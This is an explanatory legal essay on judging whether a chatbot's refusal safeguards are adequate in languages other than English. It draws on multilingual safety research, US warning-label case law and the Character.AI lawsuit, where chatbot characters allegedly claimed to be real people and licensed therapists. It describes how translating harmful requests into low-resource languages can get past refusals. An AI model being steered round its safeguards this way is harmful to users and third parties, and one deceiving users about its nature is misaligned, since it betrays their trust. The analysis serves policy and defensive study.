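# How courts and regulators could judge whether an AI safeguard was adequate in each language

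## Refusal safeguards and the people who must judge them

A refusal safeguard is the combination of training, filters and instructions that makes an AI chatbot decline harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud or self-harm. Researchers have worked on these safeguards mostly in English, but chatbots answer in dozens of languages, and tests since 2023 have found that a request a model refuses in English can get a full answer in another language. If someone is harmed after such an answer, a court may have to decide whether the safeguard was adequate in the language that person used. A regulator may face the same question before anyone is harmed. No court appears to have ruled on it yet, so lawyers have to argue by analogy from other products.

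### How a chatbot comes to refuse

A model's developer, the company that trains it, begins with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text in many languages, much of it from the web. Pre-training gives the model most of its abilities, including most of its Swahili or Bengali, but does not teach it to refuse harmful requests reliably. The developer teaches that afterwards in a much smaller round of safety training. People or other models write and rate answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers they prefer, which refuse harmful requests and help with ordinary ones.

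The deployer is the company that offers users a product built on the model. It may be the developer or a start-up that pays for access to another company's model. The deployer usually writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. The developer or the deployer can also add separate filters, usually smaller models known as classifiers or guardrails, that read the request or the answer and block it if it looks harmful.

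A system prompt can add a good deal to a model's own safeguards. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published test results for Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. The model gave a harmless response to 94.67% of clearly harmful requests with no system prompt, and to 99.53% with the system prompt of Anthropic's own consumer product. Harmful answers therefore fell from about one in 19 to about one in 213. Neither figure includes the real-time monitoring that Anthropic adds in production. A deployer that buys access to the bare model and writes a careless system prompt may therefore be selling a product with much weaker safeguards than the developer's own, so anyone judging a safeguard needs to know which configuration the user had.

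System prompts have a limit, though. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same requests under many different system prompts and asked whether the prompts made the models better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or just readier to refuse. They borrowed two measures from signal detection theory. Let H be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and FA the share of harmless requests that it refuses, and let z convert a share into a position on the bell curve. Then

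d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

measures how well the model separates the two kinds of request, and

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

measures its reluctance to refuse anything. Prompts that stressed refusal gave an average c of 0.302, against 0.553 for prompts that stressed answering, and the shift went the same way in all 13 models. The effects on d′ were small and inconsistent. Some arithmetic gives a feel for the size of this: if d′ stays at 2.4, moving c from 0.553 to 0.302 raises refusals of harmful requests from about 74% to 82%, and refusals of harmless ones from about 4% to 7%.

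Gupta and Tanwisuth did not compare languages, and they tested the three most advanced models on only 28 to 30 requests each. But if the pattern they found holds in Swahili, a deployer cannot fix a weak safeguard there simply by writing a stricter system prompt, because some of the added refusals would turn away Swahili speakers with innocent questions.

Separate filters do not necessarily solve this problem either. *AfriGuard* (2026), which introduced a set of safety tests for African languages, found that specialised guardrail models did worse than general-purpose models at classifying requests in those languages. Some refused too many requests, and others missed harmful ones.

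### Why training in English may not carry over

The basic explanation is a mismatch between pre-training and safety training. A model learns many languages in pre-training, but the later safety training does not regulate them properly, according to *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The model can therefore understand a request in Bengali well enough to answer it, even if it has seen few or no examples of refusing in Bengali.

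The published record suggests that developers and researchers have concentrated on English. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) collected nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024 and found that even Mandarin Chinese, the second most studied language, received about a tenth of the attention that English did. Half of the English-only papers never mentioned that the language was English. Of 24 leading models with a published system report, 20 had wide multilingual support, but only 5 of the developers reported safety training and adversarial testing in several languages. Some of the others may have done such work without publishing it. In two 2026 reviews, *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* and *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues also conclude that safety behaviour may not transfer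 well out of English and other well-resourced languages. According to the second review, most studies attribute this to thin coverage of the other languages in pre-training.

One disputed explanation for weaker safeguards in some languages is that the model understands those languages too poorly to recognize that a request is harmful. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested this explanation on three small open models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with plenty of web text and 43.9% in languages with very little, such as Swahili.

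Aziz and colleagues then looked at the models' activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it reads. They took the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests in ten well-resourced languages. This difference defines a direction, and a new request's harmfulness score is how far its activations lie along that direction. When they removed the direction from the activations, refusals in the well-resourced languages collapsed, which is good evidence that refusal depends on it. In the poorly resourced languages, harmful requests still scored higher than harmless ones, but their scores were lower than in the well-resourced languages, and fewer reached the range associated with refusal. Adding the direction back restored many refusals.

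So the signal was often present but too weak to trigger a refusal. Weakness doesn't explain every failure, because some requests still got an answer after the correction. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, studied one model in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Refusal directions transferred broadly to other languages when they came from languages where the model already refuses well, but those from languages where it refuses badly did not work reliably in any language. Ivanova concludes that refusal is shared across languages to varying degrees.

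This research explains how a gap between languages can arise, but it gives a court little evidence about whether a given product has one, so somebody has to test the product itself. The researchers used small models and ran them without the filters of a commercial service. Results also varied greatly between models. In the poorly resourced languages, Google's Gemma refused 70.3% of harmful requests and Alibaba's Qwen refused 28.8%.

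### What the tests count

The usual measure is the unsafe-response rate, the share of harmful test requests that receive a harmful answer. The language gap is the unsafe-response rate in one language minus the rate in English on the same requests. If a chatbot gives harmful answers to 1% of the requests in English and 6% in Swahili, the gap is five percentage points. (Yong and colleagues use "language gap" for something else, the shortage of research outside English.)

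The unsafe-response rate can be misleading in languages that a model speaks badly. Deng and colleagues sorted answers into safe, unsafe and invalid (irrelevant or incoherent), and calculated the unsafe rate over all answers. A chatbot that misreads a Swahili request and replies with nonsense therefore scores as well as one that understands the request and refuses. *AfriGuard* also warns that a model's poor command of a language can lead testers to overestimate its ability to refuse. If a developer improved a model's Swahili without changing its safety training, its unsafe-response rate could rise.

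A low-resource language is one with little digital text and few tools for training and testing AI. Both Deng and colleagues and Aziz and colleagues classify a language as low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and as high-resource if it makes up more than 1%. The label does not depend on the number of speakers. Bengali is low-resource by this measure, although Deng and colleagues count 285 million native speakers.

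In red teaming, testers try to draw harmful answers out of the system and change tactics as they go, rather than running a fixed list of requests. One firm that Anthropic hired spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get Claude Fable 5.1 to write working attacks on known software flaws, and did not get one from that model alone. Red teaming can show that a determined person can get past a safeguard, or that skilled people tried hard and failed, but it does not measure how often ordinary users receive harmful answers.

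### Two different failures

If refusals are weak in a language, people who write in it as their own language may receive harmful answers. An English speaker may also switch to that language, probably with a translation tool, to get help harming a third party. Deng and colleagues drew much the same distinction, calling the first scenario unintentional and the second intentional. Their example of the unintentional scenario was a question about how to hide self-injury from other people. ChatGPT declined to help in English and Chinese but gave unsafe answers in Thai and Swahili.

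The same weak spot can let a chatbot hurt an ordinary user and let an attacker misuse it, but the two cases call for different evidence, for example in which languages it covers. When a user is hurt in their own language, the chatbot's performance in that language matters, and it is fair to ask whether the company could have expected to have such users. An attacker can try one language after another until something works, whether or not anybody speaks it, so a single weak language undoes the protection in all the rest. In Deng and colleagues' tests, which are now old, GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 5.96% of requests on average across nine languages, but 27.30% of the requests got an unsafe answer in at least one language.

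The wording of the test requests also matters, because machine-translated requests represent an attacker with a translation tool reasonably well but poorly represent a distressed person typing informal Swahili on a phone.

In some cases, the victim will also be the person who got round the safeguard. For example, a bilingual teenager might ask a chatbot about self-harm in Swahili because it refused to answer in English.

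### An invented case

The deployer of a hypothetical consumer chatbot advertises it in English and Spanish. Its menus come in six languages, not including Swahili, but the chatbot answers in whatever language the user writes. One user talks to it in Swahili and later comes to harm.

This may be a failure of the first kind. The facts do not establish whether the conversation caused the harm, whether anybody had tested the chatbot in Swahili, or whether the deployer trained the model itself or bought access to it. But they show how easily a test programme can miss the users who matter. Anthropic ran the harmful-request tests described above in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, and the headline rates pool all seven. If the deployer relied on a test with that coverage, it would have no figure for Swahili or for Spanish, one of the two languages in its advertisements.

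### Court and regulator

A court would begin with that one conversation. It would ask what the user wrote, what the chatbot answered, and whether the company could have done something differently that would have prevented the injury. A very low unsafe-response rate is relevant to whether the company took care, but it does not settle the case, because the user before the court may be one of the few who got the harmful answer. A regulator would begin with the whole population of users, so the rate would be among the most important facts for it. A rate of 0.47% means 4,700 harmful answers for every million harmful requests, if real requests resemble the test ones.

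*A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell 2012) explains why the two inquiries also differ in depth. Regulators generally check compliance whether or not anything has gone wrong, while courts examine negligence (a failure to take reasonable care) only after harm. Suppose a $2,000 sprinkler system cuts a restaurant's long-term risk of a fire from 4% to 1%, and a fire does $100,000 of damage. The sprinklers save $3,000 in expected harm, so they are worth installing. If verifying that a restaurant has them costs $500, a regulator that checks every restaurant spends $500 on each. A court checks only after a fire, so the average cost is 1% of $500, or $5 per restaurant. Because courts investigate so rarely, they can examine much more each time, and an inquiry into a restaurant fire typically covers more than the fire code does.

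The same reasoning fits chatbots fairly well. A court can have a Swahili-speaking expert go through a single conversation line by line. A regulator couldn't do that for every product in every language, so it will probably have to settle for a standard set of tests or for checking that the company ran its own.

Shavell's model assumes that courts and regulators make no mistakes and that a check costs the same for both, though he does not claim this is realistic. The assumption is especially generous for AI safeguards, because the evidence may be gone by the time of a trial. Shavell notes that an accident can destroy evidence of the precautions someone took, and a developer may similarly have changed or withdrawn the model long before the trial.

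There are also reasons not to leave the matter to courts. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists four factors in choosing between lawsuits and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the party at fault could pay for the harm, whether it would face a suit at all, and the administrative costs. The third looks especially important for speakers of low-resource languages. Many of them live far from the company's home courts, and a person who received a bad answer in Swahili cannot easily find out that the model would have refused in English. If few of them sue, the threat of a lawsuit gives the company little reason to test in their language. The first factor usually favours lawsuits when the company understands the risk better than the authorities do, but a company that has never tested in Swahili may not understand it either.

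Shavell concludes that societies should use both regulation and liability, and that complying with a regulation should not protect a company from liability for negligence, because regulators cannot economically examine as many aspects of behaviour as courts can. On this view, the deployer of the hypothetical chatbot could pass every test a regulator set for the six languages in its menu and still face a negligence claim over the conversation in Swahili.

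## Which languages and dialects a product serves

A served language is a language or dialect in which it is fair to hold the provider responsible for how its refusal safeguard performs. The law has no ready definition for chatbots, but four possible definitions are the languages the provider declares, those it advertises in, those its users will foreseeably write in, and those the system can answer in. These definitions give quite different results for the invented chatbot and its Swahili-speaking user.

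| Test | Languages that count | Is Swahili served? |
|---|---|---|
| Declared | The six menu languages, unless the terms of use name others | No |
| Advertised | English and Spanish | No |
| Foreseeable | Any language that a fair number of likely users write | Probably, and almost certainly once the deployer's records contain Swahili conversations |
| Capability | Every language in which the chatbot gives a usable answer | Yes |

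The declared test is the simplest to apply and the easiest to abuse, because the provider writes the list of languages. That list can be much shorter than the range the model has learned. Meta trained Llama 4 on 200 languages, but its model card, reproduced on NVIDIA's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* page, names 12 as supported and puts use in any other language "out-of-scope". OpenAI says that its models are "optimized for English" but that developers can write prompts in any language.

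The advertising test bases a company's responsibility on which customers it chose to seek. The foreseeability test is closer to the ordinary idea of negligence, but it needs a threshold because almost any language is foreseeable for a chatbot on the open internet. The capability test is easy to check by typing in a request, but the ability to answer in a language is a matter of degree, and the list of languages could be very long.

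### English-only warnings in court

US courts have dealt with the related question of whether a manufacturer must print its warnings in languages other than English. Most have ruled for the manufacturer, though companies that advertised in the other language may be an exception.

That exception comes from a 1988 fire at a Florida factory. Two brothers from Nicaragua had oiled a cutting table with boiled linseed oil, and their employer alleged that the soaked rags then caught fire on their own. The can's warning about this was only in English and had no symbols. One brother could not read English and the other had trouble understanding it. The manufacturer and the retailer, Home Depot, jointly promoted products in Miami, and Home Depot regularly advertised on Hispanic television and radio and in a Spanish-language newspaper. In *Stanley Industries, Inc. v. WM Barr & Co., Inc.* (1992), federal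 judge Moreno let the case go to trial because a jury could find that an adequate warning needed Spanish or symbols. He did not decide who was liable. *Who Is the Foreseeable User* (Maier) overstates the ruling by presenting *Stanley* as a case that imposed liability.

Another federal judge in Florida, Conway (2007), later rejected this reasoning in *Medina v. Louisville Ladder, Inc.* She ruled against a man who fell from an attic ladder that he and a handyman had installed incorrectly without reading the English instructions. Conway found no indication that Florida law requires bilingual warnings on consumer products. The man pointed to Home Depot's Spanish advertising, the Spanish signs in its aisles and a state population that was roughly 20% Hispanic, but this did not change the result. Conway also excluded his expert, a mechanical engineer who had never worked on product warnings and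 had no reliable method for deciding when a product needs Spanish ones. Someone who wants to prove that a chatbot should have had better safeguards in Swahili will need an expert with more relevant experience.

In *Farias v. Mr. Heater* (2012), a federal appeals court did not choose between the two. Lilybet Farias, who read little English, used outdoor propane heaters inside her home, causing a fire. Judge Barkett found the English warnings and the pictures adequate. She distinguished *Stanley* because Farias had no evidence of marketing aimed at Spanish speakers through Hispanic media. The court did not have to decide whether Florida law imposes an automatic duty to warn in Spanish, because Farias had not appealed the ruling that it does not.

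Carlton Fields, the law firm that defended the heater companies, reads *Farias* as accepting that a duty might arise when a company advertises in another language. In *Does Florida Recognize a Duty to Warn in Spanish or Additional Languages* (2013), the firm advises such companies to be ready with warnings their audience can understand. Barkett's opinion is slightly narrower than the firm's reading, since she held only that the facts of *Stanley* were different. The firm also notes that all these decisions came from federal courts applying Florida law, and that no Florida state court had imposed such a duty.

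*Martinez v. Triad Controls* (2009), a federal case in Pennsylvania, concerned a worker who read no English and was injured by a power press built and sold in Canada in 1978. The court found no sign that the manufacturer had meant to target Spanish speakers or, as Maier notes, had reasonably expected them to use the press.

Advertising did not always matter so much. Momsen's *Discharging the Duty to Warn with Multilingual Warning Labels* describes *Hubbard-Hall Chemical Co. v. Silverman* (1965), in which two farm workers from Puerto Rico died after using a poisonous insecticide with an extensive English warning on its label. An appeals court upheld the verdict against the company because the jury could reasonably find that the company should have foreseen users who read little English and added a symbol such as a skull and crossbones.

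Momsen also discusses *Fuentes v. Shin Caterpillar Mitsubishi* (2003), an unpublished California opinion about a wheel loader with warnings only in Japanese. The court thought it foreseeable that such a machine would end up in the United States, but it ruled for the manufacturer because the injured man could not show that the company knew this would happen. The deployer of the invented chatbot would find it much harder to deny such knowledge if its servers held thousands of Swahili conversations.

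Overall, the case law supports the advertising test better than the other three, though only weakly. Based on these cases alone, a Spanish-speaking user of the hypothetical chatbot would have an argument, but the Swahili speaker would have very little basis for one.

### *Ramirez* and the defence of compliance

The best-known decision against a duty to warn in other languages rests on different grounds. In March 1986, a mother in California gave children's aspirin to her son, who was less than four months old and seemed to have a cold. He developed Reye's syndrome, a rare illness that studies had linked to taking aspirin during viral infections, and suffered severe brain damage. The package warned of the syndrome in English, but his mother could read only Spanish. There was evidence that the manufacturer knew Hispanic customers were an important part of its market and that it had advertised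 the aspirin in Spanish in Los Angeles and New York, though the mother had never seen or heard the advertisements.

In *Ramirez v. Plough, Inc.* (1993), the California Supreme Court ruled for the manufacturer. Justice Kennard's opinion relied on regulatory compliance, which is normally a weak defence. Courts usually treat a safety regulation as a minimum, so a company that obeys it can still be negligent if a reasonable company would have done more. But a court may accept compliance as sufficient if the case involves only the ordinary situation the rule-makers had in mind.

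Kennard thought this was such a case. Federal regulations specified aspirin labels down to the wording of particular warnings, and federal and California law required the warnings in English but not in any other language. She inferred that the authorities had made this choice deliberately, and she adopted their standard as the standard of care.

The boy's supporters had proposed a compromise requiring manufacturers to warn only in the languages they advertised in. Kennard rejected this too. California's legislature had passed similar rules for other transactions, and she took this as proof that it could do the same for drugs if it wanted to.

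The ruling covers only nonprescription drugs. Kennard also left open whether a company would be liable to someone who relied on misleading advertising in another language and could not read the accurate English warning. Justice Mosk wrote separately to emphasize that this question remained open. In his view, a company misleads people if it praises a drug's benefits in Spanish without warning Spanish readers of the risks in a way reasonably designed to reach them, and a jury should ordinarily decide whether the company is liable. If the invented deployer's Spanish advertisements call the chatbot a safe companion for teenagers, and its safeguard is much weaker in Spanish, Mosk's reasoning applies fairly well. His reasoning would not help the Swahili speaker, and other courts do not have to follow it.

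### Rules that follow the seller's language

Some regulations already base the language a company must use on the language it has chosen to do business in. Under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC)'s *Amended Enforcement Policy Statement Concerning Clear and Conspicuous Disclosure in Foreign Language* (1998), a disclosure that the FTC already requires must appear in the main language of a foreign-language publication. In any other advertisement, it must appear in the language of the target audience, ordinarily the main language of the advertisement. The FTC rewrote an earlier version because some companies gave the disclosure in English whenever an advertisement contained more English words than foreign ones, regardless of the audience.

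The FTC has enforced the principle set out in the policy statement. *Lost in Translation* (2026), a podcast by the law firm BakerHostetler, describes a 2017 action against a Texas car dealer that allegedly advertised attractive loans in Spanish and disclosed the limits in English small print. None of this requires a chatbot to refuse anything, but if the invented deployer had to disclose a weakness in its safeguards, its Spanish advertisements would need the disclosure in Spanish.

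The federal rule on drug labels is stricter. Under the FDA regulation, a label that contains "any representation in a foreign language" must also give all the legally required information in that language. The manufacturer must display the required wording prominently even if foreign text takes up too much room. Kennard thought it was unclear what counts as a representation. If the word covers only factual claims about the drug, a short Spanish line advising people to have the label translated might not trigger the rule.

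By analogy, a deployer whose chatbot gives advice in Swahili has made representations in Swahili and should provide the safeguards in Swahili too. This is probably the closest existing law comes to the capability test. The analogy is imperfect because a drug manufacturer writes and approves every word on its label, while nobody at the deployer may ever have read one of the chatbot's Swahili answers.

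California has also used numerical thresholds. According to Kennard, various state laws require information in a language once its speakers reach a set share of the people affected, from 1% to 10%. A threshold would make the foreseeability test more predictable, but percentages work badly for very large products. If a chatbot has 100 million users, a 1% threshold leaves out a language that 900,000 of them write in. A fixed number of users would be a better trigger, perhaps set lower for products that discuss health or self-harm.

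### Whether *Ramirez* carries over to a chatbot

A deployer facing the Swahili claim would probably cite *Ramirez*, so it is worth going through the premises of Kennard's argument.

Kennard's main premise was that the authorities had already set the standard. A deployer could rely on the same premise only by pointing to a rule that deals with the language of refusals as specifically as the FDA dealt with the language of labels. A general duty to publish a safety policy would not be enough. Kennard could infer a deliberate choice from the FDA's silence on Spanish warnings because the agency had considered other languages and even encouraged manufacturers to use them. A legislature's silence on whether chatbots refuse in Swahili is not evidence of a choice if the legislature never considered the question.

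The argument that labels lack room hardly applies to software, since a safeguard in Swahili takes no space from the one in English. The argument is also weaker now for labels themselves. Congress requires Spanish translations of key parts of pesticide labels, in stages from December 2025 to December 2030, and EPA's *Bilingual Labeling* guidance allows manufacturers to provide them through a link. The pesticide law does support Kennard in another respect, since it was Congress that required the translations, and it chose one language.

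The parties in *Ramirez* agreed that people in the United States spoke more than 148 languages. Kennard feared that if foreseeability were the test, manufacturers would have to include warnings in many of them in every box, because someone who reads only one of those languages will eventually buy the drug. This worry partly applies to AI safeguards, since testing refusals properly in 148 languages would take money and many native speakers, and some models can answer in more languages than that.

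A deployer has much more control than an aspirin manufacturer because it can decide which languages its product answers in. The FDA once observed that manufacturers could not determine, at reasonable cost, where to supply leaflets in other languages, but a deployer that keeps records of conversations can count them by language and start testing with the most common ones.

Kennard's last premise was that courts are badly placed to set such rules. A legislature could gather evidence that a court hearing one family's case could not, such as translation costs, the risks of different drugs and how many people would benefit. This reasoning applies almost unchanged to chatbots. But Kennard's solution was to adopt the standard of a better-informed body, which works only if such a body has set one. Otherwise the court has to ask what a reasonable company would have done.

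*Ramirez* therefore looks like a weak precedent for deployers, at least until some authority directly regulates the language of safeguards. *Medina* may help them more, because Conway's refusal to recognise a duty did not rely on any regulation.

### A refusal is not a label

All of these cases, including *Medina*, are about warnings. A label warns of a danger and leaves it to the user to act, while a refusal safeguard is part of how the product works. The Swahili speaker's lawyer would therefore want to argue that the chatbot's design was defective.

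The buyer in *Medina* wanted the company to add something in a language it had not used on the product, but the Swahili speaker is complaining about the product's own output in Swahili. The deployer therefore can't easily argue that it had no duty to communicate in that language.

Causation also differs between warnings and refusal safeguards. A warning works only if someone reads it and acts on it. In *Ramirez*, the family also argued that the English wording was inadequate, and Kennard replied that this could not have caused the injury because the mother never read the label. The defendants in *Stanley* made a similar argument about the two brothers. Moreno answered that a failure to read the label does not defeat the claim if the alleged defect is what made the label unreadable. This problem does not arise with a refusal safeguard, which does not depend on the user reading anything beforehand.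 The user would still have to show that a refusal would have prevented the harm.

Complying with regulations is also a weaker defence. Kennard explained that obeying a regulation does not normally protect a company, and two of her examples were design cases, one about aircraft and one about cars.

A court might not readily accept the distinction. The deployer could argue that a refusal is a message to the user, like a warning, and that the complaint is really about missing Swahili text. This argument seems unconvincing if the chatbot gave detailed harmful instructions, but it is stronger if the complaint is that an otherwise harmless answer should have included a crisis line number.

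### "English only", in English

Suppose the deployer's terms of use state that the chatbot supports only English, but it keeps answering in fluent Swahili. Under the declared test, the deployer is responsible only for its safeguards in English. Yet the disclaimer is also in English, so the people who most need it may be unable to read it. A notice in Swahili at the start of the conversation would be better, though users may reasonably stop believing it after twenty good answers.

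A disclaimer carries more weight between companies. Meta allows developers to adapt its Llama models for languages beyond the official list, provided they follow its licence and usage policy. A start-up that builds a chatbot in one of those languages has been told that Meta does not support the language, so it can hardly claim that it relied on Meta's testing. The start-up's customers have probably never seen a model card, so the start-up should not be able to use Meta's disclaimer against them.

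A deployer that does not want to serve Swahili speakers can have the chatbot reply in Swahili that it cannot help in that language. This might leave Swahili speakers worse off, since most of them ask harmless questions and would lose a useful product because of a risk that affects few of them. Maier sees a similar problem in the drug-label rule, which probably discourages companies from using any Spanish because a single Spanish phrase obliges them to translate all the required information.

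As a compromise, the deployer could have the system keep answering ordinary questions in Swahili and block only dangerous subjects. But the system would then have to recognise dangerous subjects in Swahili, which it may do badly. The deployer would therefore still have to test the filter in Swahili before relying on it.

The fairest rule for harm to users seems to combine capability and foreseeability. A language counts as served if the chatbot gives usable answers in it and the deployer knows, or could easily find out, that a substantial number of people use the chatbot in that language. If the deployer advertises in a language, that should be enough to count it as served. A disclaimer should carry little weight if the chatbot still answers in the language. No court has adopted this rule, and it would require more of companies than *Medina* or *Farias* did.

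### Dialects, mixed speech and spelling

Many people write to chatbots in nonstandard forms of a language. Singaporeans may use Singlish, an informal English with words and grammar from Chinese languages, Malay and Tamil. Arabic speakers generally learn to write Modern Standard Arabic at school but often text in Egyptian, Moroccan or another regional Arabic. Many Hindi speakers type Hindi in Latin letters, with no fixed spelling.

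The warning cases and disclosure rules address whole languages, such as English and Spanish, and give little guidance on varieties within them. Their underlying purpose is to ensure that the message reaches its audience. The federal drug statute, for example, requires wording that an ordinary person is likely to read and understand. By that standard, a dialect rarely needs its own label. Most Singlish speakers read standard English well, and a person who types Hindi in Latin letters can often read it in its usual script.

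For a refusal safeguard, it is the model that has to understand what the user wrote. A Singaporean may know standard English very well, but the safeguard could still miss a request they write in Singlish. The legal definition of a dialect should therefore probably depend on whether a substantial number of users write that way and whether there is reason to think the safeguard performs differently when they do. It should probably not depend on whether linguists consider the dialect a separate language or whether its speakers understand the standard form. By this definition, Hindi written in Latin letters could need separate evidence from Hindi in its own script, even though they are the same language.

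How a deployer groups varieties also matters. Suppose 12% of a chatbot's users write some form of Arabic, split evenly among four regional varieties with 3% each. Under a 5% threshold, a deployer that counts the varieties separately could treat none of them as served. If it counts them together, Arabic clearly passes, but the deployer might then test only Modern Standard Arabic, which hardly any of these users write. It is sensible to count the varieties together when deciding whether the language is served, and separately when deciding what to test.

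A deployer can't be expected to test every village dialect and misspelling. But it should at least look at how its users write, and be able to explain why a test in the standard language is good evidence of how well the safeguard works in untested dialects and spellings.

### Misuse by translation

So far the injured person has been the user. The advertising test does not work when someone translates a request into Swahili to get help with fraud. The victim may live in Ohio, speak only English and never have heard of the chatbot. A duty limited to English and Spanish would not protect people from this kind of fraud, because the attacker can pick a language the duty doesn't cover.

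The foreseeability test also fails if it depends on how many people normally write in the language, because a language that no ordinary customer uses has probably not been tested. A deployer can still foresee that people might translate requests into such a language to get past the safeguard. Researchers have published tests of this tactic since 2023, so a deployer could hardly claim that it was unexpected.

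The capability test is the only one of the four that fits this kind of harm, and it is less demanding than it sounds. If a model's command of a language is so poor that its instructions are useless, a missing refusal does little damage. The deployer also does not need to run every test in every remaining language, since few attackers would translate a request for a rude joke. It could concentrate on requests whose answers would justify the effort of translating, such as working malware or a script for a bank fraud.

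## What courts mean by an adequate safeguard

US law has no single test for an adequate safeguard. A person harmed after a chatbot's answer can argue that the company was careless, that the product's design was defective, that the company should have warned of a danger, or that it made false claims about safety. These arguments need different evidence, and some suit the Swahili speaker in the invented case much better than others.

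A federal court in Florida considered all four in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). A 14-year-old boy died by suicide after conversations with characters on Character.AI, a chatbot app. His mother sued the app's developer, its founders and Google. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, but Judge Conway, who had earlier rejected the claim about English-only ladder instructions, let most of it proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim, so Conway did not find that anyone had been careless or that the app was defective. The parties later settled, so no jury will decide either point.

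### Reasonable care

To win a negligence claim, a plaintiff must show that the defendant had a duty to take care, failed to take it and so caused harm. The defendants in *Garcia* said they had no duty because they had no special relationship with the boy. His mother conceded that they did not have custody of him, as a hospital does with a patient. But under Florida law a duty also arises when someone creates a foreseeable risk to others and is in a position to control it. The complaint alleged at length that the defendants knew the app's dangers, and Conway held that this was enough.

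The hypothetical deployer also controls its product, and the published tests make the risk foreseeable. A court that followed Conway would probably find a duty of care, and the parties would then argue about how much care the deployer owed to people using the product in Swahili.

Judges sometimes approach that question with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that it is negligent to omit a precaution if

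B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. If the precaution only reduces the risk, P is the size of the reduction. Suppose that testing and repairing the Swahili safeguard costs $60,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a serious injury from 10% to 2.5%. If the injury would cost $2 million, the work prevents $150,000 of expected harm a year, so the deployer is negligent if it skips it. With a tenth as many Swahili users, the work would prevent only $15,000 of harm, and skipping it would be reasonable. Small languages do badly under this formula.

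Nobody can estimate P without testing. The easiest failure to prove may therefore be that the deployer never ran even a small test in Swahili, which would have cost little and shown whether to spend more.

Courts treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care, but it isn't conclusive. The deployer could point out that hardly anyone in the industry tests in Swahili, but that wouldn't settle the case. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats lost their barges in a storm that a radio forecast would have warned them about. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand's court still held the owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap precaution.

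### Defective design

Under strict product liability, courts judge the product rather than the company's conduct, so a careful company can still lose. Courts use two main tests to decide whether a design is defective, and states differ on which they apply.

Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe in a foreseeable use than an ordinary consumer would expect. The Swahili speaker could argue that nothing about a chatbot fluent in Swahili suggests its safeguard is weaker in that language. A user who has seen it refuse something in English has even more reason to expect a refusal. But many people know that chatbots make mistakes, and most don't know how refusals work. California's Supreme Court held in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) that the test is only for cases where people know from everyday experience how safe a product should be. A court might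 apply it to a chatbot's answer to a plain question about self-harm but not to a long conversation full of indirect hints.

Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. A jury would weigh how likely and how serious the harm was against the cost of a safer design and what users would lose, such as answers to innocent questions. In California, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. This would help the Swahili speaker greatly because the deployer holds most of the evidence. Many other states require the plaintiff to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed.

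The "design" of a chatbot may be hard to identify. *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (National Law Review, 2026) suggests that the usual analysis might not fit, because no programmer wrote the rule that produced a particular answer. It cites an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote that nobody knows precisely why a generative model produces one word rather than another.

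This objection is weaker for a claim about language. It may be impossible to explain why the model answered one Swahili request, but people at the deployer decided to let it answer in Swahili, chose a filter and decided which languages to test it in. The Swahili speaker can challenge those decisions without explaining what happened inside the model.

The model's developer may also be liable. Conway held that the mother had a valid claim against Google as the maker of a component, because she alleged that Google had contributed technology to the app and substantially participated in building its models into it. Merely publishing technology that someone else copies would not have been enough. A developer that sells the same model to thousands of deployers through a standard interface falls between these two cases, because it has supplied a component but may have had no part in deciding to offer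 a particular product to Swahili speakers.

### Warning about a weak safeguard

A product can also be defective because it lacks an adequate warning. For the hypothetical chatbot, the warning would have to say that the safety features are less reliable in Swahili. *Stanley* and *Ramirez* concerned which language a warning should be in, but another question is whether the warning would have changed anything.

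In *Garcia*, the defendants objected that the mother had not alleged any habit of reading warnings or using parental controls. Conway replied that the mother needed only to allege that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers. A Swahili-speaking parent could make the same allegation. An adult already in distress would have a harder time persuading a jury that a small-print warning would have led them to end the conversation.

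Attackers can also learn from a public warning which language to try. Courts are generally reluctant to accept a warning in place of a reasonable design change that would have removed the danger.

### Claims about safety

The test under consumer-protection law is whether what the company told people was true. A company can therefore comply by describing a mediocre safeguard honestly, and exaggerating can break the law even if the safeguard is good.

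Florida's statute requires a private plaintiff to show a deceptive or unfair practice, causation and actual damage. The mother in *Garcia* alleged that characters on the app insisted they were real people and that some claimed to be licensed therapists. Conway allowed the claim because the mother also alleged that her son believed the characters were real. Conway noted that the mother never specifically alleged that he believed the therapists were licensed.

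That detail would weaken the Swahili speaker's case. The hypothetical deployer advertises in English and Spanish, so a person who reads only Swahili may never have seen its safety claims, let alone relied on them. A bilingual user who had read them would have a stronger case.

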